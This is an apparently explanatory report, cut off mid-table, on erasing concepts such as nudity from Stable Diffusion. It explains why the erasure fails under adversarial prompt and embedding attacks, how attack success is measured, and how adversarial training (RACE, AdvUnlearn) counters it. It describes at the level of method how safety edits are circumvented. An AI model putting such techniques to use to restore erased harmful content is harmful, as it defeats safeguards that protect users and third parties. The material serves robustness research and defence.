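# Adversarially robust concept erasure for diffusion models

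## What is concept erasure, and why does it fail under attack?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen "target concept", such as nudity, a painter's style or a class of objects like churches. It is needed because text-to-image models learn from billions of captioned pictures scraped from the web and pick up whatever those pictures contain. Most researchers edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose weights anyone can download, and later methods use its components and terminology.

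Before erasure, developers could filter the training data and retrain the model, but training takes a lot of compute. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the model, lists 150,000 hours of GPU time for version 1. A model trained on filtered data can also still generate nudity. On 4,703 test prompts from the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training set. Developers can instead filter the finished images, which avoids retraining. The first release included such a filter, but anyone who has the code can switch it off. Erasure changes the model's weights, so there is no separate filter to remove.

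### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion 1.4 first passes the prompt through a text encoder, the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion kept this encoder frozen while they trained the rest of the model. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to 77. Each token has a fixed vector, its token embedding. The encoder turns these into 77 new vectors of 768 numbers each, and each new vector also carries information about the words before it. The resulting 77 × 768 table is the text embedding, written $c$ in the formulas below.

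The image starts as noise. To save computation, the model works on a compressed version of the image called the latent. This is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, and it represents 512 × 512 pixels. A network called the denoiser takes the noisy latent and estimates the noise in it. The denoiser is a U-Net, which shrinks its input and then enlarges it again. It has about 860 million parameters, compared with 123 million in the text encoder, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). A small algorithm called the scheduler uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent, and the process repeats. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022) recommends about 50 repetitions. A decoder then expands the clean latent into pixels.

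The words reach the picture through the denoiser's cross-attention layers, a design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Each such layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c,$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at the current step and the $W$ matrices are learned weights. Every location in the image forms a query, and each of the 77 text vectors supplies a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more of that key's value flows into that location. The keys and values are linear functions of $c$, and the layer receives vectors, never words. Whatever supplies the vectors, a typed prompt or a program that writes numbers directly into the table, the layer treats them alike.

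Training fits the denoiser to a simple task. The developers take a picture, compress it to a latent, add a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$ (where $t$ marks the noise level), and penalise the squared error of the denoiser's estimate:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

For 10% of the examples they dropped the text, so the same network also learned to predict noise with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. At generation time the sampler runs both predictions and extrapolates from the empty one through the prompted one:

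$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right].$$

This is classifier-free guidance, which *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) proposed to make images follow their condition more closely, though with somewhat less variety. Hugging Face's library sets the scale $\alpha$ to 7.5 by default. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the image. For a target concept, this report calls it the concept direction.

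### The objective of Erased Stable Diffusion

In March 2023 Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used that direction in reverse. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, starts from a wish about images. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones. The edited model should produce an image $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

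Here $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the description $c$ fits the image, and $\eta$ sets how hard to press. An image that plainly shows the concept has a large denominator and becomes rare. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x).$$

Nobody has a classifier $P(c\mid x)$ to hand, but Bayes' rule removes the need for one. Since $P(c\mid x)=P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$ and $P(c)$ does not depend on the image, the last gradient equals $\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)$. The final step goes from gradients to noise. A diffusion model's noise estimate is, up to a negative factor that depends on the noise level, an estimate of the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. Replacing each gradient by the matching noise prediction yields the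 training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right].$$

The loss is the squared distance between the two sides. The first term on the right is the original model's prediction with no prompt, which leads to a plausible image of no particular subject. The bracket is the concept direction, and subtracting it with a positive $\eta$ pushes the prediction away from the concept. With $\eta=0$ the edited model would only ignore the word. The right-hand side is the guidance formula with $\alpha$ replaced by $-\eta$. The sampler then applies ordinary guidance, so if the unconditional prediction has barely moved, the edited model with $\eta=1$ and a guidance scale of 7.5 pushes the image away from the concept about as hard as the original model pushed towards it.

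The derivation is a heuristic because, as Ho and Salimans point out, real noise predictions come from unconstrained networks, so their difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. ESD works well enough on ordinary prompts that this has caused little concern.

One advantage of ESD is that it needs no training images. It uses two copies of the original model, one frozen and one being edited. At each step, the edited copy partly denoises a random latent, given the concept's name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent with and without the name, and one gradient step moves the edited copy's prediction towards the combination of the two. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with a batch size of one.

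The effect of erasure depends on which weights are trained. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits an artist's style, because the effect stays tied to the artist's name. ESD-u trains everything in the denoiser except cross-attention. Its effect is more global, which suits nudity, since many prompts that produce nudity never mention it. With $\eta=1$, ESD-u reduced the number of flagged images from 796 to 134. Objects were erased less cleanly. Over ten classes, a classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but for "church" it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the edited model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building. Accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

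Raising $\eta$ erases the concept more thoroughly but does more damage to unrelated ones. In a nudity test, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered classification accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%, while $\eta=10$ removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a guidance scale in autoregressive image generators, which build a picture token by token without a denoising loop. ESD is still a standard baseline, for example in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), and several adversarial methods keep its loss and change only the input at which they apply it.

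### Why the concept survives

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method, ESD, "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This was fair against the tricks of the time, since an ESD model has no filter to delete and no guidance setting to turn off, but it left out users who search for a prompt that still produces the concept. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that optimises the prompt against the model under test, on an ESD model with nudity erased. The attack success rate, the share of attacked prompts whose images a detector finds to contain the concept, was 73.24%, compared with 100% for the unedited model. Nudity had the highest rate of the concepts they tried for ESD, with 60% for churches and 36% for the style of Van Gogh.

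Concept erasure fails under attack because the training loss is much narrower than the goal it is derived from. The goal is to make images of the concept rare whatever the prompt, but the loss directly constrains the denoiser's output only at the text embedding of the concept's name. That embedding is one point in a space of 77 × 768 = 59,136 dimensions. The denoiser's ability to draw the concept is spread across hundreds of millions of weights that it also uses to draw everything else, and another embedding can still trigger that ability.

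An edit at one embedding also spreads to others, because all inputs share the same weights. The drop from 796 to 134 images, for example, occurred on prompts that mostly did not contain the word used in training. This spread is a by-product that covers typical prompts fairly well, but attackers do not search for typical prompts. They need only one input, out of an enormous number, that still produces the concept, and the training procedure never checked for inputs the edit failed to reach.

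Text embeddings close to an erased concept's own can still bring it back, not only distant ones that no sensible prompt would reach. In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) took an ESD model with nudity erased and 142 nudity-related prompts from I2P. They optimised a small perturbation of the text embedding to bring the concept back, limiting how far each number could move. Optimising at only one of the thousand noise levels was enough to restore the erased content, with success rates rising past level 500.

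The choice of which layers to edit also leaves gaps. ESD-u does not change the cross-attention matrices, and ESD-x does not change the layers that, according to Gandikota and colleagues, contribute to a visual concept even when the prompt omits it. Neither changes the text encoder, so the concept's name, synonyms and near-descriptions keep their original embeddings. The edited denoiser must suppress the concept for all of these embeddings after training on only one.

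### Adversarial training

A decade earlier, researchers had found a similar problem in image classifiers. A change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not show whether a classifier could withstand such changes. Similarly, a low count of the erased concept in images from ordinary prompts is weak evidence that an erased model can withstand attack.

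The defence that lasted was to put the attack inside the training. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with a single gradient step per image, and in 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the idea its usual form:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

Given an image $x$ with label $y$, the inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that most increases the loss of the current classifier $f_\theta$. Madry's group solved it approximately with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and moves the result back into the allowed region if it has left. The outer problem is to update the weights so that the classifier labels the perturbed image correctly. Because the weights have changed, the next search tends to find a different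 weakness. Repeating both steps throughout training matters more than any one adversarial image, since a classifier trained on a fixed set of them would only learn to handle that set.

In adversarial training for erasure, the inner attack looks for an input on which the partly erased model still draws the target concept, instead of a perturbed photograph. The outer step trains the model to give its harmless output on that input too, instead of a correct label. The original failure came from training at one embedding, so it was natural to let a search choose the embeddings.

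Concept erasure differs from image classification in ways that largely account for the difficulty of the later work. A defender can reasonably promise that a classifier will be robust on images that look identical to a given photograph, but a concept has no such natural neighbourhood. An attacker may type any words, or supply vectors that correspond to no words, and these need not lie near the concept's name. The correct label of a perturbed photograph is also known in advance, while someone has to decide what an erased model should draw instead. Diffusion models are also slow. Kim and colleagues argue that existing prompt searches took too much computation to run inside a training loop, so they looked for an attack that needs a single noise level. Robust classifiers tend to lose some accuracy on clean images, and Zhang and colleagues expected, and found, a similar loss of image quality in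 diffusion models.

The first applications came within about eight months of one another. Receler, in November 2023, trained small modules added to the denoiser. RACE (Kim and colleagues) and AdvUnlearn (Zhang and colleagues) both appeared in May 2024. RACE trains the denoiser, while AdvUnlearn chiefly trains the text encoder. Kim and colleagues claim to be first "without introducing additional modules", and Zhang and colleagues claim to be first to study the combination systematically, so both claims leave room for Receler. RECE followed in July 2024. It added the search to a closed-form edit, a weight change computed directly by a formula, building on an earlier non-adversarial method called UCE. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort methods by how they change the model. They place Receler, RACE and AdvUnlearn under fine-tuning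 and RECE under closed-form editing, two of their three categories.

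## How is the robustness of an erased model tested?

Papers nearly always measure an erased model's robustness by attack success rate. This rate depends on the attack, the prompts, the number of images and the program that judges them, so two papers can report quite different figures for the same method even if neither made a mistake.

### The test attacks

Most papers choose from the same five attacks. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, and *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced P4D. Both are prompt attacks that follow the erased model's gradients. Yimeng Zhang led both the UnlearnDiffAtk paper and the later AdvUnlearn paper. Ring-A-Bell, from *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023), is a prompt attack that uses only a text encoder. PEZ is a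 general method that uses CLIP to find a prompt that matches a picture. Circumventing Concept Erasure, or CCE (Minh Pham and colleagues, 2023), is an embedding attack.

| Attack | What the tester needs | What the search may change |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | The erased model's weights and a picture of the concept | Three to five tokens in front of each prompt |
| P4D | The weights of both the erased and the unedited model | A new prompt of 16 tokens, or extra tokens inside the old one |
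| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder such as CLIP's | A whole prompt made of real tokens |
| PEZ | CLIP and a picture of the concept | A whole prompt made of real tokens |
| CCE | The erased model's weights and several pictures of the concept | One new token embedding, which can be any vector |

Researchers call an attack white-box if it uses the erased model's weights and black-box if it does not. A tester can prepare Ring-A-Bell prompts offline and send them to any model, and Hsu and colleagues tried theirs on online services such as Midjourney. But a black-box search cannot adapt to the traces of a concept that a particular edit left in the model. White-box attacks can, but they can be slow. On one GPU, UnlearnDiffAtk took about 26 minutes per prompt on average and P4D about 35. At that rate, UnlearnDiffAtk would take about 62 hours per erased model on a standard set of 142 prompts.

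### Why a larger search space makes a harder test

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so a five-token prefix can take about 3 × 10²³ forms. That is a huge number but a finite one. An embedding attack is not limited to the vectors of real tokens and may also pick any point between them. If $A$ is the set of inputs open to a prompt attack, $B$ is a larger set that contains $A$, and $s$ measures how clearly the concept appears, then

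$$\max_{v\in A}s(v)\;\le\;\max_{v\in B}s(v).$$

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) tests with CCE as well as UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell because the best input in the larger space is at least as effective as the best one made of real words. In the AdvUnlearn paper, Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for CCE's higher success rate against their model (39.44%, against 21.13% for UnlearnDiffAtk).

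The inequality applies to the best input that exists, though, and a search may not find it. Chin and colleagues ran a version of P4D that didn't round vectors to real tokens, which gave the search more freedom. Against ESD with nudity erased, this version succeeded on 13.32% of prompts, while the ordinary version succeeded on 50.65%.

CCE and UnlearnDiffAtk also search different spaces, neither of which contains the other. CCE learns one vector for the whole concept, while UnlearnDiffAtk fits a separate prefix to every prompt, so a model could withstand either attack and fail under the other. A careful tester runs several attacks and reports the worst result, as *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) does. An average can hide how vulnerable a model is to the strongest attack. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion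 Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) averages the rates from three attacks and from ordinary prompts, which gives ESD 48.77% on nudity, although UnlearnDiffAtk alone reaches 80%.

A failure under CCE matters more when people can download the model's weights, because they can then insert any vector, while customers of an online service can usually only type prompts.

### Attack success rate

Let $\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_N$ be the attacked prompts, $G_\theta$ the erased model and $f$ a detector that returns 1 if an image contains the target concept and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is

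$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(G_\theta(\tilde y_i)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues' UnlearnDiffAtk paper separates prompts that work without an attack from prompts that work only with one. In the test of ESD on nudity, 29 of the 142 prompts (20.42%) worked without an attack. The attack raised the total to 108 (76.05%), so 79 of the successes needed it.

The same paper also tested random text, a control that later papers rarely repeat. With 40 tries per prompt, random text succeeded on 57.75% of prompts. Most of ESD's failures therefore did not require gradient-based search, which added about 18 points. A second control, which changed only the random starting noise, gave 14.01%. That figure is the average share of successful images per prompt, not the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 40 tries, so it is not comparable with the others.

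The detector depends on the concept. For nudity, nearly everyone uses NudeNet, which detects body parts and gives each a confidence score. Yin and colleagues count an image if any body part scores at least 0.45. Chin and colleagues also use 0.45, but apply it to a score for the whole image. *TEA* (2026) uses 0.6 for most of its tests and 0.45 for one prompt set. A higher threshold can only lower the success rate on the same images. For violence and illegal activity, researchers use Q16, a classifier that labels an image as harmful or not.

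The usual classifier for objects is a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For styles, it is a vision transformer fine-tuned on paintings from WikiArt, which chooses among 129 classes. Style results depend heavily on how many of the classifier's top predictions are counted. When UnlearnDiffAtk attacked ESD with Van Gogh erased, Van Gogh was the top prediction for 32% of the images and among the top three for 76%. Counting only the top prediction misses some convincing imitations, while counting the top three probably includes pictures that only resemble the style. Later papers, including Yin and colleagues', mostly use the top prediction.

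Chin and colleagues concede that their detectors are "not error-free". If a detector catches a share $a$ of the images that contain the concept and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the rest, a model with a true rate $r$ will have a measured rate of $ar+b(1-r)$. With $b$ at 3%, a perfectly erased model would still score about 4 out of 142. Differences between rates near zero can therefore come entirely from detector errors.

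The prompts differ between papers too. Papers commonly test nudity with the 142 I2P prompts that the UnlearnDiffAtk paper used. That paper also used 756 prompts for violence and 727 for illegal activity, while Kim and colleagues and Yin and colleagues use only 101 and 98. Styles and objects get 50 prompts each. GPT-4 wrote the object prompts, and the researchers checked that the unedited model drew the object.

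Other papers use different prompt sets. Hsu and colleagues started from 95 nudity prompts, and *Semantic Surgery* (2025) uses 380 for Ring-A-Bell. Chin and colleagues kept only prompts on which the unedited model produced nudity and the erased model did not. This left 361 prompts for ESD, and every success on them is due to the attack. Their 50.65% success rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 76.05% above.

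### What a sample of 142 or 50 can show

AdvUnlearn's 21.13% on nudity is 30 prompts out of 142. If those prompts are a random sample of the prompts a tester might have chosen, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad \hat p=\tfrac{30}{142},\quad n=142,\quad z=1.96.$$

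The resulting interval is roughly 15% to 29%. AdvUnlearn's 2% on Van Gogh's style is one image out of 50, with an interval of about 0.4% to 10.5%. Even 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 7%.

Samples of this size easily separate AdvUnlearn from ESD, whose attack success rates are 73.24% on nudity and 36% on Van Gogh. With 142 prompts, the difference between two independent rates must be about 9 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level when both are near 20%, and about 12 points when both are near 50%. Yin and colleagues report a rate of 12.68% on nudity for their own method, S-GRACE, which is 18 successful prompts compared with 30 for AdvUnlearn. If the samples are treated as independent, this difference falls just short of significance. Both papers used the same 142 prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more sensitive, but it would need the individual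 results. The difference between UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D against ESD (108 and 99 successes) is also too small to show which attack is stronger.

With 50 prompts, a method that allows no successful attacks differs reliably from another only if the other allows at least six. Yin and colleagues list attack success rates of 0%, 2% and 4% for S-GRACE, AdvUnlearn and RACE on Van Gogh. These rates correspond to zero, one and two images, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

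These intervals cover only chance in the choice of prompts, but laboratories also differ in how they train the erased model and run the attack. For ESD on nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk, the published attack success rates are 76.05%, 73.24% and 80%, and chance could explain the differences. For AdvUnlearn under CCE, the rate is 39.44% (56 prompts) in its own paper and 57.75% (82 prompts) in Yin and colleagues' paper. That gap is too wide for chance, so the two set-ups must have differed in a way that affected the result.

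Results in a single table can also come from different laboratories. Yin and colleagues copied published figures where they judged the settings to be the same. Their table therefore lists an ESD result from the RACE paper next to an AdvUnlearn result from another paper, in which ESD scored 7 points lower than in the RACE paper.

### What makes a robustness claim weak

Because running new attacks is slow, many papers test on existing lists of adversarial prompts. *TEA* does this for its black-box tests, with prompts from Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA. Such lists can expose a weak model. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), ESD reproduces the erased concept in 26.5% of cases on an ordinary prompt set and 66.7% on an adversarial one. A good score on a list is weaker evidence, because it only shows that the model resists prompts that worked on something else.

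Chin and colleagues tested whether prompts that defeat one model also defeat another. They attacked a strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers images away from unsafe content during generation, and only 17.78% of the prompts they found also worked on ESD. When they attacked ESD directly, they succeeded on about half of their test prompts. The two percentages have different denominators, but a tester who used only the prompts found on Safe Latent Diffusion would have thought ESD much safer than it was.

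Even a new attack can fail because the defense hampers its search, although prompts that get past the defense exist. When Chin and colleagues left the steering of Safe Latent Diffusion on while P4D searched, the attack succeeded on 25.67% of prompts. When they turned the steering off for the search and back on for the test, the rate rose to 40.98%. Researchers who study image classifiers call this problem obfuscated gradients.

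The measured success rate also depends on the number of images generated per prompt. Yin and colleagues generate one, while Chin and colleagues generate three and count the prompt as a success if any of them shows the concept. If each image independently had a 21% chance of showing the concept, the success rate would be 21% with one image per prompt and $1-0.79^3$, or about 51%, with three. The difference would be smaller if some prompts nearly always worked and others never did. Still, anyone who wants a forbidden image can generate several, so testing one image per prompt understates the risk.

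In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) add extra noise during generation, run the model several times and keep the image closest to the target concept. In some cases this recovers a concept that an optimised attack could not. They also ask the erased model to fill in a missing part of a picture of the concept. All the erased models have a classifier accuracy between 61.7% and 69.1% on this test, against 77.7% for the unedited model. But this accuracy is measured on the whole picture, most of which the tester supplied, so the similarity score for the filled region alone is more informative.

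### Image quality as part of the test

A model that draws only noise would pass every attack, so a success rate means little without a measure of utility. The standard one is the Fréchet Inception Distance. The tester generates images from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, and passes them and a set of real photographs through an image-recognition network called Inception. If the network's outputs have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the generated ones, then

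$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

FID compares whole collections of images, so it can detect blurred or monotonous output but does not measure whether an image matches its caption. The CLIP score measures this match as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption, averaged over all pairs.

FID and CLIP scores are hard to compare between papers. FID tends to be higher on smaller samples, and Kim and colleagues generate 5,000 images, the AdvUnlearn paper 10,000 and Yin and colleagues 30,000. CLIP scores are reported on different scales. The unedited model scores 0.311 in the AdvUnlearn paper and 31.34 in Yin and colleagues' paper, which multiplies the score by 100. Kim and colleagues report values near 0.8 for ESD, probably because the original definition of the score multiplies the cosine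 by 2.5.

Damaged models do turn up in practice. In the AdvUnlearn paper's tests, a method called EraseDiff reduced the attack success rate on nudity to 2.11%, compared with 21.13% for AdvUnlearn. But the EraseDiff model had an FID of 233, compared with 16.7 for the unedited model, and produced much the same image for every prompt. Yin and colleagues deliberately created a similar case by removing the part of their loss that protects other concepts. The attack success rate fell to 0% and the FID rose to about 87. They call such a model "trivially robust".

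## How can a model be trained against an attack while it forgets?

Adversarial training for erasure must remove the concept for inputs found by an attack search while preserving the model's other abilities. Researchers formulate this as one optimisation problem nested inside another.

### The two-level problem

In the AdvUnlearn paper, Zhang and colleagues state the problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\in\mathcal N(c)}\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c').$$

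Here $c$ is the concept's name and $\mathcal N(c)$ is the set of inputs the search may try, such as the name with a few added tokens. The right-hand problem is the inner attack, which finds $c^*$ for the current weights $\theta$. The left-hand problem is the outer step, and the two steps alternate for a fixed number of rounds.

For the erasure loss, Zhang and colleagues start from ESD's. Their attack loss is

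$$\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c')=\mathbb E\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

The attack's loss is small when the edited model, given $c'$, predicts the same noise as the original model did given the concept's name. The edited model then generates what the original would have generated for that name.

Mathematicians call a nested problem like this bi-level optimisation. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that Madry's formula for image classifiers is the special case in which the attack loss is the training loss with its sign reversed. The attacker and the defender then play a min-max game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

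Erasure does not fit the special case, and a little algebra shows why. Write $p$ for the edited model's prediction at the attacked input, $e$ for the original model's prediction given the concept's name, and $u$ for its prediction given an empty prompt. The attack loss is then $\|p-e\|^2$. ESD trains $p$ towards $u-\eta(e-u)$, so the erasure loss is

$$\|p-u+\eta(e-u)\|^2=\|p-e\|^2+2(1+\eta)\,(p-e)\cdot(e-u)+(1+\eta)^2\|e-u\|^2.$$

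In a pure min-max game, the attacker would maximise this whole expression, including its first term, the attack loss. But someone trying to restore the concept wants that loss to be small. Maximising it favours inputs on which the prediction is very wrong in any direction, so the outer step would train on inputs that produce garbage instead of churches. Using separate losses for the attacker and the outer step avoids this.

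In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that having the attacker maximise the same loss the model minimises has a weakness even for classifiers. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels sees two perturbed versions of an image. On the first, it gives the right label a probability just above 1/1000 and each of the others about 1/1000, so it is correct but its training loss is high, about 6.9. On the second, it gives the right label slightly less than half and a wrong label slightly more than half, so it makes an error but its loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the training loss picks the first image and misses the error. Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong label beats the right one. For classifiers, the practical gain was modest. Their method was about as robust as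 standard adversarial training, though it avoided robust overfitting, a known failure of the standard method.

Separate losses also complicate the outer step. The best attack depends on the weights, so the exact gradient of the outer problem includes a term for how $c^*$ would move if the weights changed. In a min-max game, that term vanishes once the attacker has reached the optimum, but with separate losses it generally does not. RACE, the method described next, omits the term and treats the attacked input as a constant during each weight update. Alternating the two steps therefore only approximates the two-level problem, and the justification for doing so is empirical.

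### Why one noise level can be enough

RACE makes 3,000 searches for some concepts, which would take UnlearnDiffAtk about 54 days at 26 minutes per prompt. RACE's search is much faster because it works at a single noise level, an idea Kim and colleagues took from a result about classification.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, showed that Stable Diffusion can label pictures without any further training. They add noise to a picture, run the denoiser once for each candidate caption and choose the caption that gives the smallest error in predicting the noise. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

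$$p(c_i\mid x)\approx\frac{\exp\{-\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i,t)\|^2\}}{\sum_j\exp\{-\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_j,t)\|^2\}},$$

because the average prediction error approximates, up to a constant, the negative log-probability of the picture given the caption.

An attack runs this classifier backwards. It fixes a picture of the concept and searches for the embedding with the highest probability of being its caption. The model's prediction errors for the other captions do not depend on that embedding, so maximising its probability amounts to minimising the model's prediction error when given that embedding. This error is Stable Diffusion's ordinary training loss, but the attack optimises the embedding and keeps the weights frozen.

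In principle the error is an average over all thousand noise levels. Li and colleagues found that it varies widely between random noise samples, but that the difference in error between two captions on the same sample varies much less, so one sample is often enough to tell the captions apart. On a set of pet photographs, accuracy from a single noise level was highest near level 500, halfway to pure noise. Kim and colleagues reasoned that one level might also be enough for an attack. On an ESD model with nudity erased, their single-level attacks succeeded 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the level, compared with 14% for the prompts alone.

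This argument has a gap, though, because the classifier ranks a short list of captions, while the attack can adjust 59,136 numbers, enough to fit the peculiarities of one noisy latent instead of the concept. Li and colleagues themselves got better accuracy from several evenly spaced noise levels than from repeated trials at level 500. Yin and colleagues found that embeddings fitted to a single sample produced images that matched the concept less well than embeddings fitted to 100 samples did.

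The classifier result does not predict the best noise level for an attack either, since the attack's success rate kept rising after level 500. This is probably because the perturbation stayed in place for the remaining denoising steps, so an attack at a higher noise level influenced more of the image.

### The RACE training loop

RACE starts from a model that ESD has already edited, and keeps a frozen copy of the original. It then repeats the following round 3,000 times for styles and explicit concepts, and 2,000 times for objects:

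1. Draw random noise and a random noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000. Denoise down to level $t$ with the concept's text embedding $c$, which gives a partly formed picture $z_t$.
2. Create a perturbation $\delta$, a table of the same size as $c$, and fill it with random values between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. Compute how the edited model's noise-prediction error at $c+\delta$ changes with each entry of $\delta$. Move every entry by 0.025 in the direction that lowers the error, and bring any entry that has left the range back to ±0.1. Do this ten times.
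4. Update the weights once so that the edited model gives its harmless output at $c+\delta$.

The third step is projected gradient descent, in which ten moves of 0.025 can take an entry from one end of the range to the other. Like ESD, the loop needs no images and no prompts beyond the concept's name. Yin and colleagues timed a RACE run with 1,000 searches at 72 minutes, of which the searches took 30, or less than two seconds each.

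Kim and colleagues tested limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, at which the ten-step attack succeeded on nudity in 94%, 96% and 99% of cases. They chose 0.1, rejecting 0.2 because a stronger attack could damage image quality. Using 20 steps did little better than ten. It is unclear which models they attacked. They list the rates under the names of the RACE models, which would mean that RACE barely withstands its own inner attack. If the rates instead describe the ESD models that RACE started from, they are far above the 40% to 60% in the earlier test.

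The loss in the fourth step is ESD's with one change:

$$L_{\text{RACE}}=\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]\Big)\right\|_2^2,$$

with $\eta=1$. The edited model receives the perturbed embedding $c+\delta$, but the frozen model computes the target from the clean embedding $c$. For a given latent, every perturbation within the limit therefore has the same target.

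Kim and colleagues compared this loss with a version that uses $c+\delta$ on both sides. For nudity, the one-sided loss gave an FID of 25.16 and a CLIP score of 0.745, compared with 33.12 and 0.726 for the two-sided loss. The one-sided model also produced nudity on fewer of the 142 ordinary prompts, 5% against 8%, but that difference of about four images is too small to matter.

The gap in quality probably arises because the search fits $\delta$ to the edited model, while the frozen original may produce something unrelated from the same vector. The two-sided loss subtracts that output too, so the edited model also unlearns things outside the concept.

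### What RACE achieved

Kim and colleagues tested RACE with UnlearnDiffAtk. RACE does not train against a search over real tokens, so this tests whether resistance to small changes in the text embedding carries over to actual prompts.

| Erased concept | Attack success, ESD | Attack success, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
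| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal activity | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Golf ball | 16% | 6% | 20.64 | 25.38 |
| Parachute | 60% | 38% | 19.72 | 26.42 |

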